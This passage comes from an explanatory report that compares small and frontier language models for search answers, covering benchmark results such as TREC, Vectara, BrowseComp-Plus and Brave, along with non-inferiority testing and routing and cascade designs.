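| brief-hybrid | GPT-5.6-Sol | $2.16 | 0.892 | 0.691 | 0.644 |
| sol-default | GPT-5.6-Sol | $1.57 | 0.790 | 0.679 | 0.630 |
| facets | GPT-5.6-Luna | $0.04 | 0.831 | 0.627 | 0.390 |
| owa-glm5 | GLM-5 | $0.52 | 0.853 | 0.550 | 0.288 |
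| facetrag | GPT-OSS-120B | $0.11 | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.139 |
| Median of all entries | – | – | 0.716 | 0.488 | 0.155 |

The most striking result for someone choosing a model is that facets, on the cheap tier of a strong model family, came close to the top model, sol-default, at about a fortieth of the cost. Facets cost 4 cents per report. Its coverage of the human-written points, the facts that people thought a report needed, was higher than sol-default's in the first batch and only 0.05 lower in the second.

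facets fell far behind sol-default on the machine-written nuggets. Its reports averaged 613 words, compared with 883 for sol-default's, and longer reports tended to cover more of the machine-written list. It would be reasonable to give the human lists more weight, because people chose the points in them. But the larger gap on the machine-written lists still matters for a team whose users want exhaustive reports.

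The table compares whole systems, so it can't show how much each model's writing contributed. It also can't show that extra stages make up for a model that writes poorly. Facetrag ran the most searches and had separate steps for choosing evidence, drafting and checking citations, but it had the lowest coverage of the seven systems.

A simple length check would have prevented one of the GLM-5 system's failures. For a request about rules on AI in hiring, the system wrote a 922-word draft, and the reviewing step then called for a citation in the opening sentence. The model returned only that sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted it as the finished report, which scored zero for coverage. Even a perfect score on that request would have added only 0.04 to the system's average of 0.550, so most of its shortfall against the Sol systems had other causes.

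### When readers preferred the cheaper system

Human assessors also compared reports from sol-research-first and owa-glm5 with those of other entrants. In the first batch, where they judged each report as a whole, owa-glm5 did better than sol-research-first on 13 of 17 requests. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006). Owa-glm5 also cost less than a fifth as much to run.

On a request about school safety, the GLM-5 report covered a quarter of the vital points and the Sol report covered three quarters. But the GLM-5 report won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the Sol report won six, tied two and lost six.

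The GLM-5 reports were easier to read. Their sentences averaged 22 words against 35, and the reports were about 150 words shorter. But assessors' preference for them wasn't strongest on the requests where their readability advantage was largest. Zendel and colleagues therefore treat readability as only a possible reason for the preference. Tone, structure or how the model handled uncertainty could matter as much.

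In the second batch, assessors preferred Sol's reports instead. They had written nuggets before comparing the reports, which may have affected their choices. The requests also differed, and the reversal could be due to chance (p = 0.110). The two batches show that readers can prefer a system whose reports are less complete, so a team should find out how much its own users care about completeness.

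GLM-5's success shows that readers can prefer a cheaper open-weight model to a more expensive closed one. It isn't evidence for small models, because GLM-5 has hundreds of billions of parameters.

The results also depended on the automatic judge. On the same 20 requests, one RMIT system won 17.5% of comparisons with the organisers' baseline when GPT-5.6-Sol judged, 25.0% with Terra and 45.0% with Luna. A company could therefore report the same system as clearly worse than the baseline or nearly level with it, depending on which of these related models it used as the judge.

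Luna judged its own reports just as harshly. When it compared facets with the baseline on all 119 requests, facets won 13. Sol-default won 107, although the two systems scored similarly on the official human-written lists. The team found that such preferences tended to favour longer reports, which would put a small model that writes briefly at a disadvantage.

### Unsupported content in summaries

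In Baturova and colleagues' test, faithfulness generally rose with model size within the Qwen3 family. Vectara, which sells tools for AI search, found a different pattern among larger models. For its leaderboard, Vectara asks each model to summarise the same set of more than 7,700 articles, using only what each article states. It then uses its own detector to check the summaries for unsupported content.

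Vectara launched the current version of the leaderboard soon after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, had the lowest rate of summaries with unsupported content, at 3.3%, compared with 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and the mid-size GPT-OSS-120B were all above 10%. Newer models have replaced most of these, but the results clearly show that a cheap model can stay closer to its source than much stronger ones.

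One explanation is that stronger models add more of their own reasoning. Vectara instructs the model not to infer anything, so a sensible conclusion that isn't in the article can count against it. But some inferences are useful in a search answer. A reader who asks whether a herbicide is safe for a particular lawn may need the model to connect the name of the grass on one page with a warning on another.

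Summary length may also affect the results, because longer summaries contain more claims and one unsupported claim is enough to fail a summary. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, which is worth reading alongside its hallucination rate.

The task also rewards caution, because a summary can pass by copying a few safe sentences. Models may decline to summarise some articles, and these refusals don't count towards their rate. To limit this problem, Vectara reports how often each model answers and ranks only those that answer at least 95% of the time.

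The detector is another source of doubt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes Vectara's work on FaithJudge, a replacement developed because existing detectors had limitations. FaithJudge gives a language model examples of unsupported content that people have marked. It also covers question answering, which is closer to what a search feature does. A few points' difference on the main leaderboard is therefore a weak reason to choose a model, though a fourfold difference deserves attention.

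### When the evidence doesn't contain the answer

A model that summarises good evidence well may still go wrong when the evidence doesn't contain the answer. Aizip's *Evaluating Small Language Models as Summarizers for Local RAG System* introduced RED6k, a set of about 6,000 questions with retrieved passages, mostly from manuals and policy documents. To create some of the unanswerable cases, Aizip removed the top three search results and kept those ranked fourth to tenth. The remaining passages look relevant but lack the information needed to answer the question, as often happens in a real search.

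Aizip gave the same 1,000 questions and passages to 11 open models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the answers. When the passages contained the answer, all the models kept to them well, although they often addressed only part of the question. They all did much worse when they should have declined to answer or asked for clarification.

Size did not determine which models did best. BitNet, with about 2 billion parameters, wrote some of the best answers but was poor at declining to answer. Llama 3.2 1B asked better clarifying questions than several larger models. In Pandey's results, wrongly declining to answer accounted for 24% of failures in the 7-billion-parameter model but 7% in the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. How the developer trained a model probably matters more here than a difference of a few billion parameters.

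Only about a tenth of the questions in Aizip's sample were unanswerable, so each model was tested on around 100 questions it should have declined to answer. That is enough to reveal a general weakness but not to rank similar models. Aizip also found that its judge was right 98% of the time about whether the passages were sufficient when it hadn't seen the model's answer, but as little as 60% of the time when it saw the answer first. Testers should therefore decide which questions are answerable before reading any model's answers.

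Frontier models are better than small ones at not inventing figures, but they vary. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested in August 2026 whether models would invent a figure that a long document didn't contain. GPT-5.5 didn't invent one on 98.1% of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, scored 100%. With 204 questions, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is much too large to be chance.

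The effect on users depends on how often search fails. If one query in ten lacks the evidence for an answer, a model that invents something in 19% of those cases gives 19 invented answers per 1,000 queries, while one that does so in 2% of them gives two.

Aizip and Dilmegani used different tasks, and neither tested small and frontier models on the same questions. A team can make that comparison by giving both models its own saved evidence, with and without the passages that contain the answer.

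### The gap for each task

None of these studies separately scored how models handle conflicting pages. Suppose one passage is a herbicide's current label, another is the 2019 label with different advice on reseeding, and a third is a shop's page that repeats the old advice. A model that follows the majority will give the outdated advice. To answer correctly, it has to take account of the dates and give more weight to the manufacturer than to the shop. A frontier model may be better at this, since interpreting evidence was where the larger models did best in the scholarly and TREC tests, but a team would have to write its own test cases to find out.

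| Task | Most relevant result | What to expect from a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying out one fact | Baturova and colleagues: 0.71 for a 4-billion-parameter model, 0.73 for GPT-5-mini | Recent models of 4 to 8 billion parameters can match a cheap closed model. Older and smaller ones fall well short. |
| Combining pages | Zendel and colleagues: 1.267 out of 3 for Qwen3-Next with another agent's evidence, against 2.267 for a GPT-5.6 system | A large gap on long reports, probably a smaller one on short answers. The cheap tier of a strong family may come close on the main facts. |
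| Resolving conflicts | No separate score in any of these tests | Unknown. Test it before relying on a small model for prices, rules or medical advice. |
| Abstaining | Aizip: all 11 models weak. Dilmegani: 81% to 100% for the frontier models named above, on a different task | Frequent mistakes below 4 billion parameters. Check each candidate, because frontier models vary too. |
| Citing | Kelber and colleagues: 17.7% with 3 billion parameters, 24.9% with 8 billion | Weaker citations than from a larger model, even when the answers are equally correct. Training on cited answers can close much of the gap. |

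## Better search results against a better model

In RMIT's tests, changing the main model affected report scores far more than adjusting the search did. But Brave, which sells search data, argues that "context quality matters more than model capability". If Brave is right, a search company should spend on retrieval and run a cheap model.

### The case for better evidence

The best support for this view comes from outside Brave. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI wrote to be very hard to answer from the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned 830 of them into a controlled test in which every model searches the same 100,195 documents. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly with BM25, a long-established method of ranking by keywords, and 35.4% with a neural retriever that matches meaning. When the researchers skipped the search and gave it every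 document that people had marked as evidence, it answered 93.5% correctly. GPT-5, a much stronger model, reached 70.1% with the neural retriever.

No real search engine could supply evidence that good, because Chen and colleagues found candidate pages by giving OpenAI's o3 model the answer to each question and asking it to look for support. People then checked and completed the set. But the 93.5% shows that GPT-4.1 usually failed because it hadn't found the right pages, rather than because it misread them.

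Search quality can matter more than the model on easy questions too. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 for the delivery company DoorDash, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Without search, GPT-4o-mini got 9.7% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 54.9%. With the same search service, they scored 86.4% and 86.5%. Switching GPT-4o-mini to the weakest of the five search services tested cut its score to 70.3%.

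### Brave's two evaluations

Brave bases its claim on comparisons of whole products. It randomly sampled 1,500 real queries, such as "does iphone collect data when off", and collected answers from five products, including its own assistant, Ask Brave, which combines Brave's prepared passages with the open-weight model Qwen3.

Two judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared every pair of answers to each query in both orders, to control for position bias. Five products make ten pairs, so each judge made 20 comparisons per query, or 30,000 in total. Brave ran the test in November 2025 and again in June 2026.

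| Product | November: rating out of 5 | November: won | November: lost | June: Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.71 | 59.9% | 10.1% | 1157 |
| Ask Brave | 4.66 | 49.2% | 15.8% | 1169 |
| Google AI Mode | 4.39 | 27.1% | 38.2% | 1000 |
| ChatGPT | 4.32 | 23.9% | 42.2% | 880 |
| Perplexity | 4.01 | 10.5% | 64.3% | 695 |

The ratings out of 5 make the first round look closer than it was. Grok led by only 0.05 points, but it won 60% of its comparisons, compared with 49% for Ask Brave.

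The June figures come from a Bradley–Terry model, whose strengths are converted to the Elo scale used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, a product with a lead of d points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons with the other product, counting ties as half a win. Ask Brave should therefore win 51.7% against Grok, which it leads by 12 points, and 73% against Google AI Mode, which it leads by 169.

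With 1,500 queries, the margin of error on a head-to-head share is about 2 points, so the June result is better read as a tie with Grok than as a win. PPC Land (2026) pointed out that Brave mentions a 95% confidence interval in its chart but doesn't give one. It also found that Brave had labelled a column of scores from 5.0 to 0.0 as quality ratings, when they actually count how many rivals each entrant beat. Perplexity's 0.0 therefore means it lost every match-up, not that its answers were worthless.

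### What the evaluations leave open

Ask Brave differed from its rivals in its model, evidence, instructions and answer style. Brave credits the evidence, but it didn't run a frontier model on that evidence or Qwen3 on anyone else's. Its success could therefore have come from stronger evidence rather than better writing, as the small model's did in the earlier two-by-two example. Brave could at least run a frontier model on its own LLM Context passages.

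The ranking also only partly fits Brave's explanation. Brave says products with limited access to a search index trailed, but Google, which Brave describes as the largest search engine, came third.

Brave also entered an older version of Ask Brave in June, which may be a more useful comparison. It scored 1098, so the new version should beat it about 60% of the time. If only the evidence had changed between the two versions, this difference would directly measure the effect of better evidence. But as PPC Land notes, Brave doesn't say how the versions differ.

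Brave's own results suggest that the model matters too. In September 2025, Brave credited a model update with raising its single-search accuracy on SimpleQA from 86.1% to 90.8%. The share of attempted answers that were correct fell slightly, from 93.8% to 93.4%, so the improvement came from answering more questions.

Other details make the result hard to apply to small models:

- Brave doesn't state the size of its Qwen3 model. The family runs from 0.6 billion parameters to 235 billion, so the writer could be small by any definition or too large for most companies to run on every query.
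- A scraping service collected the rivals' answers as a logged-out visitor would see them. Companies often keep their strongest models for paying users, so Qwen3 may not have faced a frontier model at all.
- Brave chose the queries, the entrants and the scoring method, and it sells the search data that the result promotes. It withholds the queries to protect privacy, so nobody else can repeat the test.

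The choice of judges is less of a concern. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had no product in the contest, so any bias the judges had towards their own model family shouldn't have decided the result. But the judges' preferences don't show which answer was correct.

The test is still informative as a comparison of products. On queries like Brave's, the judges clearly preferred Ask Brave's answers to those that Google AI Mode, ChatGPT and Perplexity gave anonymous visitors, by margins much too large to be chance. A company can therefore build a competitive search assistant on an open-weight model, though how much of that success comes from the evidence is still unknown.

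### Filling a gap in knowledge

A test in fusion physics shows more directly how retrieval affects a weaker model. For *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues wrote 250 questions with experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Two models answered the questions from memory, then with evidence from each of two research systems. Three language models graded the answers, and any answer with a critical physics error could score at most 40%.

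| Model | From memory | First research system | Second research system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Retrieval cut GPT-5.4's lead over Gemma 4 from about 28 points to 15. Gemma 4 improved because it made fewer critical errors, while GPT-5.4's small gains were within the margin of error. The retrieved papers probably contained little that GPT-5.4 hadn't already learned.

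The evidence closed only about half the gap, and Gemma 4 with retrieval still scored well below GPT-5.4 without it. Half the questions required a numerical calculation or a derivation, and even when a paper contains the right equation, the model still has to work through it. On SimpleQA, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini with search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro without it by more than 30 points, because the task is almost entirely finding the fact.

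### Simple lookups with a search tool

The DoorDash test also included harder questions from FreshQA, which covers facts that change, such as who won the latest Super Bowl, and from HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one page. All the results in the table use the same search service.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | Best of the other four models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 86.4% | 87.0% | 0.6 points |
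| FreshQA | 61.0% | 73.0% | 12.0 points |
| HotpotQA | 41.0% | 47.7% | 6.7 points |

Errors in SimpleQA's answer key limit how high a model can score, but that limit doesn't fully explain the near-tie, since Claude Sonnet 4 reached 90.5% with Anthropic's own search. Leaked answers may also contribute, because copies of SimpleQA have spread across the web and a model that finds one only has to copy the answer. Brave removed such pages from its SimpleQA test and says that other companies don't do so consistently.

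Results for models that a company could run itself are more mixed. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two open models a web search tool for a set of French trivia questions. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 51% to 63%, while the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a much newer model of about the same size, rose from 47% to 79%. The two scored similarly without search, but Qwen was far better at using it. A small model can therefore fall behind even on lookups if its developer hasn't trained it well to use tools.

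### Questions that need many searches

On BrowseComp-Plus, a better search tool didn't make weak models perform as well as strong ones. The last column shows how often each model searched with the neural retriever.

| Model | Keyword search | Neural search | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 |
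| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |

Better retrieval helped every model, but it also widened GPT-5's lead over Qwen3-32B from 52 points to 60. GPT-5 with keyword search also beat gpt-oss-120b with the neural retriever, so on these questions the stronger model helped more than the better search. Some of GPT-5's lead may come from memory, since it answered 26.2% of the questions without searching, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its training data included BrowseComp.

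Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, although it was instructed to use the search tool. Adding a second tool, for opening whole documents, raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6% but Qwen3-32B's only from 10.4% to 11.7%, because Qwen3-32B rarely used it.

Mid-size models have improved a lot since then. In *SearchArt* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 58.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, about the same as Qwen3.5-397B (58.3%), which has nearly fifteen times as many parameters. On the original BrowseComp, which uses the live web, the larger model led by 78.6% to 61.0%, so the tie may not extend beyond BrowseComp-Plus's fixed collection.

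The software around the model also matters a great deal. *Octopus* (2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B on BrowseComp-Plus in four ways, without extra training. The model scored 36.8% as a single agent with room for 32,000 tokens of text, 56.1% with a longer input, and 64.9% with software that lets it split the work into branches. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) reports 84% for Qwen3.8-27B on 100 of the questions, using better tools for exploring the documents.

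Models under 10 billion parameters have done far worse, though the available results are for older models. A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained for search got 7.7% of answers exactly right in *CAFE* (2026), and another got 3.5% with keyword search in *MetaRAG* (2026). Qwen3.5-9B's trivia score suggests that a current model would do better, but doesn't show by how much.

*Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (Zhuang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares three OpenAI models, including a recent frontier model, on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions. All three use the same tool, in which a keyword search copies matching documents into a folder and the model looks through them with ordinary file commands.

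| Model | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | $0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | $1.25 |

The full model scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini, but with 100 questions, that gap could easily be due to chance. The full model also reached its step limit on eight questions, so a higher limit might have increased its lead. GPT-5.4-nano scored 14 points lower than the full model and cost a twenty-fifth as much.

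*BrowseComp* (2026), a set of results from OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, compares combinations of models and search providers on the live web. It comes closest to the experiment missing from Brave's evaluations. With up to 25 turns and Perplexity's search, the cheap DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 77.0%. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.8% with Exa's search, at seven times the cost. Better search made up for the weaker model in this comparison, as Brave claims it can. But with Perplexity's search, Sol scored 82.4% and Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0%. DeepSeek's score comes from only 100 questions, so the 5-point gap between it and Sol may be due to chance, though the 12-point gap between it and Opus 5 is less likely to be.

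### Why lookups reach parity first

A simple factual question usually contains the search terms needed to answer it. Someone who asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 can type the question into a search engine and find the name on the first good page. According to *EffGen* (2026), SimpleQA questions take 2.1 steps on average, typically one search and one extraction.

By comparison, one question from BrowseComp-Plus asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. It has three authors; one was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making*. The question never mentions bread, so a model has to guess the topic, search for candidates, look up their authors, and drop each candidate that fails a condition.

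Small differences in reliability grow over many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 99%. A test of a few hundred one-step questions could miss that gap. But if a question needs ten steps and any mistake ruins the answer, the models score about 60% and 90%. Real agents can recover from a bad search if they detect it, so the real gap is smaller.

Small models also tend to stop searching too soon. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the smaller Qwen3 models searched less often than the larger ones, despite having less built-in knowledge. The smaller models either made up an answer or got the format of the search command wrong. But more searching isn't enough by itself. In *SAGE* (2026), a test on scientific literature, Gemini 2.5 Flash made nearly twice as many searches as GPT-5 on short-answer questions and still did much worse.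 This was apparently because GPT-5 divided up the questions better and aimed its searches more precisely.

Liu, Sun and colleagues tested reading separately from searching by giving Qwen3-1.7B the evidence that Qwen3-32B had gathered for 926 questions it answered correctly. The small model got 74.7% of them right. They compare this with 47.9% when the small model searched for itself, and conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. But the 47.9% appears to come from a different set of questions, which wasn't limited to those the larger model could answer, so the true gain is probably smaller. The small model also failed on about a quarter of the 926 questions, even though the same evidence had been enough for the larger model.

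Training can correct the tendency to stop early. Liu, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to search for every fact instead of relying on memory. On HotpotQA, where most questions need two facts, its word-overlap score rose from 42.3 to as much as 58.2, close to Qwen3-32B's 60.3. On BrowseComp-Plus, the same approach raised its score from 3.2 to at most 10.0, less than half of Qwen3-32B's 21.0.

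## Deciding whether the small model is good enough

Two models almost never get exactly the same score, so to test whether a small model matches a frontier model, a team must first decide how large a gap still counts as a match. This gap is the *margin*. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the small model matches if its accuracy is at most 3 points below the frontier model's on the same queries and evidence. Statisticians call this *non-inferiority*. *Equivalence* also requires that the small model isn't better by more than the margin, but a team that wants to save money doesn't need to show that.

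Each important score needs its own margin, and the small model has to pass on every one. For a search answer, these scores cover at least the direct answer, the vital facts, harmful false statements, citation support, and declining to answer when the evidence is missing. Without separate margins, a small model could make up for poor citations with more complete answers.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show a match

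Suppose a team tests two models on 100 queries. Both are right on 75 and wrong on 10. Only the frontier model is right on 10, and only the small model is right on 5, so the frontier model scores 85% and the small model 80%. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the 15 queries where the outcomes differ, gives a p-value of 0.30, meaning that if the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would happen 30% of the time. The team could therefore truthfully report no significant difference.

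The 90% confidence interval runs from 11 points worse to 1 point better. The results are consistent with either a tie or a serious loss of quality. A smaller test is even less likely to find a significant difference, so a team that wanted to report a match could get one by testing fewer queries.

This mistake is common. Halsey (2025) reports in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that about half of scientific papers present a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence, 59 of which claimed equivalence after a non-significant test. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance or came with the question-by-question results a reader would need to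 check the claim.

The right test uses the interval. The small model passes if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies above −3 points.

### How many queries the test needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of queries when both models answer the same ones:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / m²

Here *m* is the margin and *d* is the share of queries on which exactly one model succeeds. If the team accepts a 5% chance of passing a model that is really 3 points worse, z₁ is 1.645. If the team wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of passing a model that is really just as good, z₂ is 0.842. If *d* is 0.15, n is 2.487² × 0.15 / 0.03², or about 1,030.

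| Plan | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 3-point margin, outcomes differ on 15% of queries | 1,030 |
| Outcomes differ on 25% | 1,720 |
| 2-point margin | 2,320 |
| 1-point margin | 9,270 |
| 3-point margin, but the small model is really 1 point worse | 2,320 |

Testing both models on the same queries saves a lot of work, because queries that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference between their scores. If each model got its own queries and both were right 80% of the time, the team would need about 2,200 queries per model.

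With 1,030 queries, the small model passes only if its measured score is at most about 1 point below the frontier model's. A model that is really 1 point worse would pass about half the time, even though it is well within the margin. Singh also applies the formula to equivalence claims, where it gives only about 60% power because the interval has to stay inside both limits. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,430 queries.

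The 15% is an assumption, so the team should estimate the real figure in a pilot. In 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found a median of 12%, and a small model probably differs more from a frontier model than from a compressed copy of itself. Models with equal scores can also differ in this way. In 145 of the comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

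Averaging several runs per query reduces the part of the disagreement that comes from random variation between runs. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging each question's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference between two models from 1.7 to 3.5 times its standard error.

Other features of a real test raise the number of queries needed. Ten queries about the same football match tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than ten unrelated queries. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test that accounts for such groups. Requiring the small model to pass on several scores also lowers its chance of passing overall. With 80% power on each of four unrelated scores, a small model that is as good as the frontier model would pass all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Raising its chance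 of passing all four to 80% takes about 1,760 queries. Errors by an automatic judge also add uncertainty, even after correction.

### Choosing the margin

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement instead of picking a round number. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), for example, uses 3 points partly because the smallest gain from moving from a 3-billion- to a 7-billion-parameter model was 5.2 points. With a margin larger than 5.2 points, a real improvement would have counted as no difference.

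A search engine company can also express the margin in money. At the prices used earlier, the cheap model saves about $99,000 a day on a million answers. If its accuracy is 3 percentage points lower, it gives 30,000 more wrong answers a day, so the company saves $3.30 for each additional wrong answer. That may be acceptable when users ask who won an award, but not when they ask about a drug dose.

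Drug regulators have dealt with the same temptation to make the test easier. The European Medicines Agency's consultation draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires companies to fix the margin before the trial and does not let them widen it on the assumption that the new drug will have other advantages. A search company knows its saving in advance, so it can reasonably take cost into account when it sets the margin, but the saving does not justify changing the margin after the company has seen the results.

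The agency also warns that a trial that is poor at detecting differences makes two treatments look alike. It considers a third group on a placebo the best protection. A team testing search answers can likewise add a model it knows is worse, such as an old one with 1 billion parameters. If the test can't distinguish that model from the frontier model, a tie between the small model and the frontier model isn't evidence that they are equally good.

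### When the average hides the harm

In *Query Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 open models with retrieved text. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Yi-1.5-9B got 46.7% right and Llama 3.3 70B got 46.3%. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Yi got 50.7% and Llama got 68.9%. These models date from 2024, but the same calculation works for any pair. If 95% of queries resembled PopQA and 5% resembled MedMCQA, the larger model's average lead would be less than 1 point. The small model could therefore pass a test that allowed it to trail by up to 3 points on average, despite being 18 points worse on the medical questions.

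A random sample wouldn't reveal this reliably. If 5% of queries are medical, a sample of 1,030 contains about 52 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points, so the team has to collect medical queries separately. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action does much more harm, and a 2-point margin for medical queries takes about 2,320 of them. If the team can't collect that many, it hasn't shown that the small model matches the frontier model, and it should use the frontier model for medical queries rather than widen the margin to fit the sample.

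Breaking news also needs its own sample and margin, because a small model that does well on settled facts may still repeat an outdated page.

Separate margins protect each group of queries, but a team may also want a single error total weighted by harm. In an invented example, 9,500 of 10,000 queries are ordinary lookups and 500 are medical, and the team counts each medical error as 20 ordinary ones.

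| Model | Errors on lookups | Medical errors | All errors | Weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 570 (6%) | 70 (14%) | 640 | 1,970 |
| Frontier | 665 (7%) | 40 (8%) | 705 | 1,465 |
| Small for lookups, frontier for medical | 570 | 40 | 610 | 1,370 |

The small model makes fewer errors overall but does more harm. This holds whenever a medical error counts as more than about 3.2 ordinary ones, so the exact weight matters little here. Using both models gives the best result and costs about $160 at the earlier prices, compared with $110 for the small model alone and $1,100 for the frontier model alone.

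But this assumes that the software recognises every medical query. If it sends one in five of them to the small model, medical errors rise from 40 to 46 and the weighted total rises to 1,490, which is slightly worse than using the frontier model for everything.

Giving every answer on a topic the same weight is also crude, because a medical answer that omits a brand name is less harmful than one with the wrong dose. In any weighted total, many small gains can outweigh a few dangerous errors, so dangerous errors need a separate limit. Even if a sample of 300 answers contains none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

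### Choosing the model before it writes

A router chooses between the models before either one generates an answer. Hybrid LLM and RouteLLM, two systems mentioned by Do Rosario and Atef, learn to make this choice from features of the query and from people's preferences between answers. Routing adds almost no cost because only one model generates an answer.

The main weakness of a router that sees only the query is that it can't tell whether the search found good evidence. For example, a simple question about whether a herbicide is safe on St Augustine grass is easy to answer if the search returns the product label, but hard if it returns only a forum argument.

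*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) describes this problem at the Danish National Encyclopedia. The researchers wanted to predict which queries needed a compute-heavy search, in which a language model writes an imaginary answer and the software looks for similar text. A simpler search found documents for 72.2% of 1,000 real queries, but their best classifier sent over 90% of 5,000 other real queries to the compute-heavy search.

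Running the cheap search first, and the expensive one only when the cheap one found nothing, raised the average quality score by 0.14 on a five-point scale and cut waiting time by 32% compared with always running the expensive search. The test used the same writing model throughout, so it doesn't show how much a search engine could save by switching models. A search can also find a document that doesn't contain the answer. Still, the result supports making the choice after retrieval.

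Zhang and colleagues' RAGRouter, which has about 136 million parameters, chooses a model after retrieval. It uses the query and the retrieved text to predict which model will answer correctly. On average across their tests, its choices led to correct answers 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the best single model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 61.2% for the best router that didn't use the documents.

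A faster version of RAGRouter picks the most efficient model whose predicted score is close enough to the best. Llama took about 2 seconds per query. When limited to an average of 1 second, RAGRouter scored 87.5% on trivia, almost the same as Llama's 87.9%. The time limit reduced accuracy most on the medical exam questions, where errors would matter most. RAGRouter scored 62.6% on them, 6 points below Llama.

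Even a perfect router would have scored only 76.8%, because none of the 15 models answered the remaining questions correctly. In a search product, the router therefore also needs the options to search again and to decline to answer.

### Small model first, frontier model if needed

In a *cascade*, the small model writes every answer, a program checks it, and the frontier model writes a new one if it fails. If the small model costs 1.1 cents per answer, the frontier model costs 11 cents and 20% of answers fail the check, the average is 1.1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3.3 cents, plus the cost of checking. Users whose answers fail have to wait for both models. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a cascade incurs the cost of the small model on every query, and several times over if the check compares several of its answers.

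The obvious way to check a search answer is to test whether the passages support each claim, but this is expensive with current checkers. One of the cheap checkers described earlier accepted 89.5% of supported claims and caught 67.8% of unsupported ones. If its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly reject 43% of answers that contain five supported claims (1 − 0.895⁵) and pass about 21% of answers in which one of the five claims is unsupported. To address this, Do Rosario and Atef use a cascade inside the check, in which a frontier model reviews only the claims that the cheap checker is unsure about.

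Some systems save money by not checking short answers. *MemFlow* (2026), which answers questions from an agent's stored memories, doesn't check answers of up to six words, plain numbers, or a "yes" or "no". This would be a bad rule for search, because a short answer can do harm if it's wrong. Someone told "yes" when they ask whether glyphosate spares grass could kill their lawn, and someone given the wrong number for a drug dose could take too much.

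Another check is whether several small models agree. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025), the query goes to a large model if the small models' answers differ in meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* describes a system of this kind that matched a 70-billion-parameter model with 40% of the computing, but also cites evidence that agreement works less well for short factual answers from memory. Agreement can also mislead in search, because if every small model is given the same mistaken forum post, they may all agree on the wrong answer.

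A support check would also pass that answer, or one that leaves out the most important warning. A stronger model can't fill gaps in the evidence, so a cascade should check whether the evidence is sufficient before calling one, and search again if it isn't.

### Small models that draft for a large one

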